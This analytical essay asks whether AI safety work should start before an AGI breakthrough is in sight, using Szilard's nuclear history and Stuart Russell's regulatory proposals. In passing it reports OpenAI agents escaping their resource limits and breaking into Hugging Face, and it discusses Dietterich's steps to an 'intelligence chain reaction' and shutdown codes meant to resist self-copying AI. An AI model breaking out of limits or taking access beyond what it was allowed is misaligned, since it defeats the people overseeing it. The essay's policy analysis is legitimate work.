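Let p, the chance of a breakthrough before we look for signs of one, be 20 per cent. If we then find no signs, that chance falls to 2.4 per cent when u, the probability of seeing no sign of a breakthrough that is coming, is 0.1. It falls to 11 per cent when u is 0.5 and only to 18 per cent when u is 0.9, so in the last case the search barely changes the estimate. The critics' reply therefore works only if u is small.

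History doesn't suggest that u is small. Rutherford predicted the neutron twelve years before it was discovered, but hardly anyone expected fission or the ceramic superconductors, and the transformer was public before its importance was obvious. These are a few famous cases and could easily mislead, but they are still better evidence about u than the confidence of people who say they see no breakthrough coming.

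"In sight" is also ambiguous. It could mean that somebody can describe the missing idea. No breakthrough is in sight in that sense until it has more or less happened, so the critics' claim is true but gives no information about timing. It could also mean that a known line of research could plausibly supply the idea. The claim would then be informative, but several of the critics themselves reject it. LeCun thinks his own research is such a line. Brooks expects several rival successors to today's neural networks by 2036, with no clear winner, and points out that the enormous cost of training current models gives researchers a strong incentive to find a replacement.

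A useful warning sign must be one that people can check for, agree on beforehand and expect to see well before the danger. Szilard's condition about neutrons met the first requirement. The nearest equivalent in AI may be a proposal by the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich in MIRI's 2015 collection. He listed four steps to what he called an "intelligence chain reaction": a system must run experiments, discover new simplifying structures from them, design new algorithms or computing mechanisms, and give these the autonomy and resources to repeat the process. He thought only the last step was dangerous, and knew of no system that had done it.

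An inspector could look for Dietterich's fourth step inside a company. Dietterich thought it would be easy to prevent, because engineers routinely limit the resources a new system can use during testing. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be under such limits when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. They had not taken the fourth step, because they were not designing their successors, but the limits he was counting on had failed.

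## Does the argument justify acting before the breakthrough is in sight?

If a breakthrough could arrive without a recognisable sign, anyone who waits for one may start preparing too late. Russell's asteroid example illustrates this, since the right time to start depends on how long a defence takes to prepare as well as on when the asteroid arrives. He later asked for "regulation with teeth" and compared it to building a planetary defence system before a disaster, according to the World Economic Forum.

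Nobody knows how long it would take to learn to control AGI, or when AGI will arrive, but a hypothetical example shows how both affect the chance of being ready in time. Suppose the work would take between 5 and 30 years, with all durations in that range equally likely, and that the breakthrough comes 6.5 years before AGI, as the discovery of fission did before the atomic bomb. If researchers start only at the breakthrough, their chance of finishing in time is (6.5 − 5) ÷ 25, or 6 per cent. If they start 15 years earlier, they have 21.5 years and a 66 per cent chance.

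### Work on a machine nobody has designed

The 66 per cent figure is based on the assumption that work done before the breakthrough is as useful as work done after it. Critics doubt this. LeCun, for example, compared AI safety research to making turbojets safe before anyone had built one. The table gives the chance of finishing in time if only part of the early work is useful.

| Share of early work that proves useful | Start 15 years before the breakthrough | Start 30 years before |
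|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 6% |
| One tenth | 12% | 18% |
| Half | 36% | 66% |
| All | 66% | 100% |

Even if nine tenths of the work is wasted, starting 15 years early doubles the chance, but only from 6 to 12 per cent. The case for starting early would be much weaker if the breakthrough gave 20 years' warning, because researchers who waited for it would then have a 60 per cent chance.

Russell wrote in his 2014 essay, in a passage quoted by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, that even fairly unintelligent systems that work among people will need goals that match human values. A household robot that misreads its owner's wishes is a problem with or without AGI, so research on it would not be wasted even if no breakthrough came. Researchers could also test their ideas on such robots and learn from the failures.

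It is less clear how much of this research would carry over to AI with a different design. Techniques that depend on a model having learned from human writing probably would not, but methods for machines to infer what people want from how they behave are more likely to.

AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* describes a more general argument for pessimism, that AI safety work combines features very few successful efforts have shared. On this view, the danger is new, eminent scientists are not very worried, the prediction is complicated, the remedy has no other use, and people must start at least 15 years ahead, with one attempt and no feedback. But successes may be rare only because few people have tried. AI Impacts lists only four cases that fit reasonably well. Three are actions by Szilard, and the fourth is Wells's novel about atomic war. If Russell is right about household robots,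 AI safety research also fits the description less well than the pessimists suppose, because it has other uses and gives some feedback.

### Ten per cent and one in 80 million

Early in 1939, after the news of fission reached America, Szilard wanted Fermi to keep quiet about the possibility of a chain reaction. The physicist Isidor Rabi took the message to Fermi, who answered "Nuts!" Fermi explained that there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons, which might then make a chain reaction possible. Rabi asked how remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it". A fuller version in Lex Books' *Quotes by Richard Raby* has him add that he would get excited if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him a ten per cent chance of dying.

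Rabi's comparison is inexact, because the doctor's ten per cent is the chance of death, while Fermi's was the chance of a chain reaction, and several more things had to go wrong before anyone died of it. If a chain reaction had a one in five chance of leading to a German bomb, the chance of a German bomb was 2 per cent. Rabi was still right that the risk was too high to ignore, because Szilard was asking for very little. He wanted physicists to hold back some papers while he and Walter Zinn measured the neutrons, which they did that March. Szilard later recalled that he and Fermi both thought they were being conservative, Fermi by playing down the possibility of a chain reaction and Szilard by assuming that it would work and taking precautions.

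People who worry about AI can fairly cite Rabi as a reason to take a modest probability seriously. He gives less support for acting before a breakthrough is in sight, because by 1939 the breakthrough had already happened. An experiment could also settle Fermi's doubt within weeks, whereas nobody has proposed one that would show how far off AGI is.

The worry about acting on small chances is more serious when the chances are far below ten per cent. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that it is rational to wager on God because the possible reward is infinite. In Bostrom's version, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a large reward. Pascal doesn't believe him. The mugger then claims magical powers and raises the reward until even a tiny chance of it is worth more, on average, than the wallet. If Pascal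 decides by multiplying probabilities by payoffs, he has to hand over the wallet.

Reasoning about extinction in this way has the same problem. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million when they weigh the costs of safety rules. At that rate, with eight billion people alive, a research programme costing $1 billion would be worth funding if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 80 million. Nobody can tell a reduction of that size from none at all, so this reasoning could justify almost any programme.

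Concerned writers usually answer that the chance is not tiny. On the page that retells Rabi's story, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that a sufficiently remote possibility is not worth thinking about, even if it might kill us. Davidson's range of 1 to 18 per cent for AGI by 2036 is far above the odds in Pascal's mugging, though it covers only the arrival of AGI and not what happens afterwards.

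Russell's 2014 condition, that there should be a convincing argument for a "more-than-infinitesimal possibility", also gives some protection against the mugger. His claim would meet the probability threshold, since one in a trillion is more than infinitesimal, but he has no convincing argument because he offers no reason to believe him except the size of the reward. CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* reports that Russell thought the arguments of Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro remained largely unchallenged.

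The mugging problem can return even if the danger is large, because one grant or one researcher may change it by only a tiny amount. A tiny chance of making a difference can still justify acting when there is good evidence for the estimate. Wearing a seat belt on a single trip has far less than a one in a million chance of saving the passenger's life, but it is sensible because accident records support the figure. Nobody has comparable records for AI safety research, so a donor should ask how a project would help rather than fund it just because the possible catastrophe is large.

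### False alarms and present harms

If the chance of a breakthrough within some period is 5 per cent, preparations for it will look premature 19 times out of 20. Some of the losses are easy to bear, such as the salaries of researchers who turn out to have worked on the wrong problem, but others are harder to recover from. If a rule delays a useful medical system for five years, people may die who would have been saved, and people who have heard several false alarms may ignore a true one.

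Russell replies that if people do not deal with the risks, there will be no benefits. He cites nuclear power. After the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, several European countries abandoned it or announced plans to, and between 1991 and 2010 the world added about a tenth as much net capacity per year as in the years just before Chernobyl. But the accidents were not the only cause, since American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island in 1979. The example also shows only how a disaster can set back an industry, while the critics are asking what is lost through caution when there would have been no disaster.

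Critics also object that concern about future machines draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. Russell told the Senate in 2023 that regulation should respond to present harms while adapting to growing risks. He discussed biased decisions, fake news sites, lost jobs and social media systems that may learn to manipulate their users, and he wanted a law to remove systems from the market if they broke basic safety requirements. Such a law could address both present harms and future risks. The objection is stronger against research on how to control a machine nobody has designed, which could not reduce present harms and competes for some of the same money and people.

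Sarah Erfani, a professor at the University of Melbourne, spoke on a panel with Russell in New Delhi in February 2026. According to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026), she did not expect "doom and gloom in the next five years", but she thought people had to start understanding and reducing the risks now or it would be too late. She disagreed with Russell about how soon catastrophe might come but reached much the same conclusion about when to start.

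### What Szilard's early action achieved

Szilard tried to prepare for atomic weapons both before and after the discovery of fission, so his is one of the few cases we can use to test the claim that acting before a breakthrough is in sight is justified.

Szilard's secret patent was the only one of these efforts that came before the breakthrough. He recalled that he knew from Wells's novel what a chain reaction would mean and did not want the patent to become public. The British War Office turned it down, but the Admiralty accepted it in February 1936, after he wrote that the process could lead to bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. Wellerstein told Grace that a secret patent was also a way to get military experts to look closely at the idea, and that Szilard hoped they would pay for research. They did not, and Wellerstein could not say whether the research would have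 found fission, since Szilard was looking for a different kind of reaction.

Wellerstein thinks Szilard was better placed than anyone to see what fission meant because he had been thinking about the problem for five years. He was only about a week ahead, because other physicists soon had the same idea. But Szilard had also thought about the consequences, and he started asking people to keep quiet.

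Szilard had persuaded physicists in the United States, Britain and Denmark by the spring of 1939, but Joliot-Curie refused, and his team's two papers in *Nature* ended any hope of keeping the chain reaction secret. A plan like Szilard's fails if one group declines. If ten groups each independently have a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all ten agree is 35 per cent. Some refusals were principled. Ord notes that Bohr believed science had to be completely open and rise above national disputes.

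Szilard did better afterwards. He stopped Fermi from publishing a finding that graphite, which slows neutrons down, would work well in a reactor, and he stopped a physicist named Turner from publishing the idea of a plutonium bomb. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly and never corrected the mistake, so they relied on heavy water, and the Allies repeatedly sabotaged the Norwegian plant that made it. It is unclear whether Fermi's silence kept Germany from building a reactor, because Soviet physicists published the correct result for graphite in the American journal *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans apparently did not notice. The silence also led Soviet scientists to guess that the Americans were working on a bomb, because well-known physicists had stopped appearing in the journals.

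Szilard and Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939, warned that Germany might build atomic bombs. Physics World gives the usual account, that the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, but Wellerstein doubts this. Roosevelt set up a committee with a small budget, and by Ord's figures the Americans had spent only about $15 million by September 1942. Wellerstein says the real push came in 1941 from British scientists and from Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research. He thinks the bomb would have arrived at about the same time without the letter, though he calls this speculation. Ord gives Szilard more credit for starting the government's involvement.

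Grace reached a mixed verdict in her 2015 study for MIRI. She found that Szilard had correctly predicted that a chain reaction was possible, could produce a bomb and could matter in the conflict with Germany. She could not tell whether he meant the patent to hide the technology or to bring it to the military's attention, and concluded that it did neither. His campaign for secrecy probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average over the ways events might have gone. It may have made little actual difference, because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons. The letter to Roosevelt led to the committee, but the committee does not seem to have caused the later acceleration.

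MIRI published these conclusions with a note that nobody had independently vetted them. The study covers one man, whom MIRI chose because people already cited him as a success. Its main conclusion about Germany depends on what would have happened without him, which no document can settle. Wellerstein, whom Grace interviewed, said that his own interpretations were stronger than those historians usually give.

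Early action can also help to create the danger it is meant to prevent. Britain and the United States started their programmes largely because they feared a German bomb, yet Ord finds it puzzling how little they spied on the German effort. Szilard helped to build the first reactor because he feared that Germany would get the bomb before the Allies. In an interview published by the American Institute of Physics, he recalled telling Fermi, after the reactor ran in 1942, that it would go down as a black day in the history of mankind. By 1945 he was trying to stop his own side from using the bomb on Japanese cities, and his petition may never have reached President Truman.

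There is a similar case in AI. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, Russell defends Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, against the charge that he talks about extinction to raise his company's value. Russell points out that Altman was already giving such warnings in 2015, before OpenAI existed. This is good evidence that Altman was sincere. It also shows that a person can worry about a technology early and then build it.

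### What different actions would need

Safety research is the easiest response to justify, because it is cheap and doesn't stop anyone from doing anything else. In the open letter he drafted in January 2015, Russell asked only for more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial. By the end of March, about 300 research groups had applied for grants, according to Slashdot's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*. A small chance of a sudden breakthrough is enough to justify such research if some of it is likely to carry over to a new design.

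Monitoring is also cheap, but people must agree in advance which signs matter and who must act on them. In Paris in February 2026, Russell asked an audience to imagine that the world was building AGI, had set up tests, and found that the systems were failing them and behaving dangerously. He said ironically that he was sure people would respond to such "flashing warning signals", according to The Straits Times' *AI triggering ‘flashing warning signals’, researcher says*. He thought the scenario had already happened. Officials can also neglect evidence they already hold, as the chairman of the American uranium committee did with the British report in 1941.

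Liability, which makes developers pay for the harm their systems cause, requires no forecast of a breakthrough, because it applies only when harm occurs. It works badly for very large harms. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The average damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its average loss is at most $1 billion. Liability therefore gives it at most a tenth of the incentive it should have to prevent the damage, and no incentive to prevent extinction. Compulsory insurance could close some of the gap for smaller disasters.

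Licensing, which requires a regulator to approve a system before anyone can sell it, holds back products that may be harmless, so its supporters need evidence about those products and a test that a safe one could pass. Russell's preferred model is nuclear power. He said in New Delhi that European plants must keep the risk of failure below one in 10 million a year, and that AI was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". He mentioned companies that put the risk of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent and engineers who put it at 60 or 70. Those figures are only 1 to 7 million times the limit he gave. His larger factor fits the limit of one in 100 million that he has used elsewhere. He also compared a yearly limit with guesses that cover no stated period, though the gap is enormous either way.

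A regulator could not check such a limit by testing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a failure happens less than once in 10 million years of operation, engineers would need about 30 million years without one. Nuclear engineers instead calculate the risk from the known failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. Russell told the Senate that nobody knows the internal principles by which large language models work, so nobody can calculate their risk this way. A licence with his limit would therefore keep such models off the market until somebody finds a way to analyse them or builds a different kind of AI. He may want that, but he would then need evidence strong enough to justify something close to a ban. A looser licence would need less evidence but give less protection.

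A pause needs still more justification, because it stops work on systems that nobody has yet shown to be dangerous. Its supporters have to explain what people would do with the time, and they face the problem Szilard had with Joliot-Curie. Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* describes a conversation in which Russell said that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would both stop if everyone else did. So far, nobody has agreed to stop.

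### How Russell's proposals changed

In 2014 Russell wrote that "No one in the field is calling for regulation of basic research". In 2023 he was one of more than 1,000 people who signed a letter asking for a six-month pause on more powerful AI systems. In September 2026 he told NDTV that governments should set "non-negotiable preconditions" for releasing an AI system. He compared these to the requirements for aeroplanes and medicines, so he was in effect asking for a licensing system.

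These positions are closer than they look. He ruled out controls on basic research in 2014, and he explained in a World Economic Forum video that the 2023 letter didn't ban research either. It asked companies to pause developing and releasing more powerful models so that "regulation can catch up". His premises had changed because there was now something to regulate. ChatGPT had reached the public, and he thought the technology was moving fast while governments moved slowly. He also said that Altman had essentially agreed with the letter and wanted governments to enforce strict safety criteria. That September he complained that officials were "running around like headless chickens" after a decade of ignoring warnings (Fortune, 2023).

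Two more premises had changed by 2026. Russell could now point to AI systems that had escaped their makers' control, including the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and regulation no longer looked infeasible. He told Gilman that the White House had begun talking with the main AI companies about a system like the Food and Drug Administration's, which would have been unthinkable six months earlier. The Commerce Department had just ordered Anthropic to suspend a new model three days after its release because of the model's hacking abilities, though it lifted the restrictions a few weeks later.

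When Amodei called for slower progress, Russell told NDTV that this was like driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wanted a barrier that companies could cross only by demonstrating that their systems were safe. He also wanted countries to agree on "cast-iron guarantees" that systems their makers could lose control of "cannot be built, let alone deployed". This goes further than controlling products and is closer to the control of research he had rejected in 2014.

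The new proposals rest on what companies are already building, and none of the changed premises concerns an unforeseen breakthrough, so the Rutherford story does little to support them. If paradigm sceptics are right, a pause on the largest models would not delay the missing idea, and might hasten it by sending researchers elsewhere. Szilard had his idea while crossing a street, so a government that wanted to prevent the next one would have to control basic research, and Russell was probably right that this can't be done.

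It could instead control what people do with the idea afterwards. In ERR's Estonian interview *TI pioneer*, Russell argues that nobody can stop software from spreading, so chip makers should build in safety locks that users can't remove. He also wants a cryptographic shutdown code that a dangerous system could not crack or delete when it copied itself, though he admits this would be technically difficult. Such locks would work even if nobody knew the new system's design in advance, as long as it needed chips that had them. A system that ran on older chips, or on far fewer of them, would avoid the locks.
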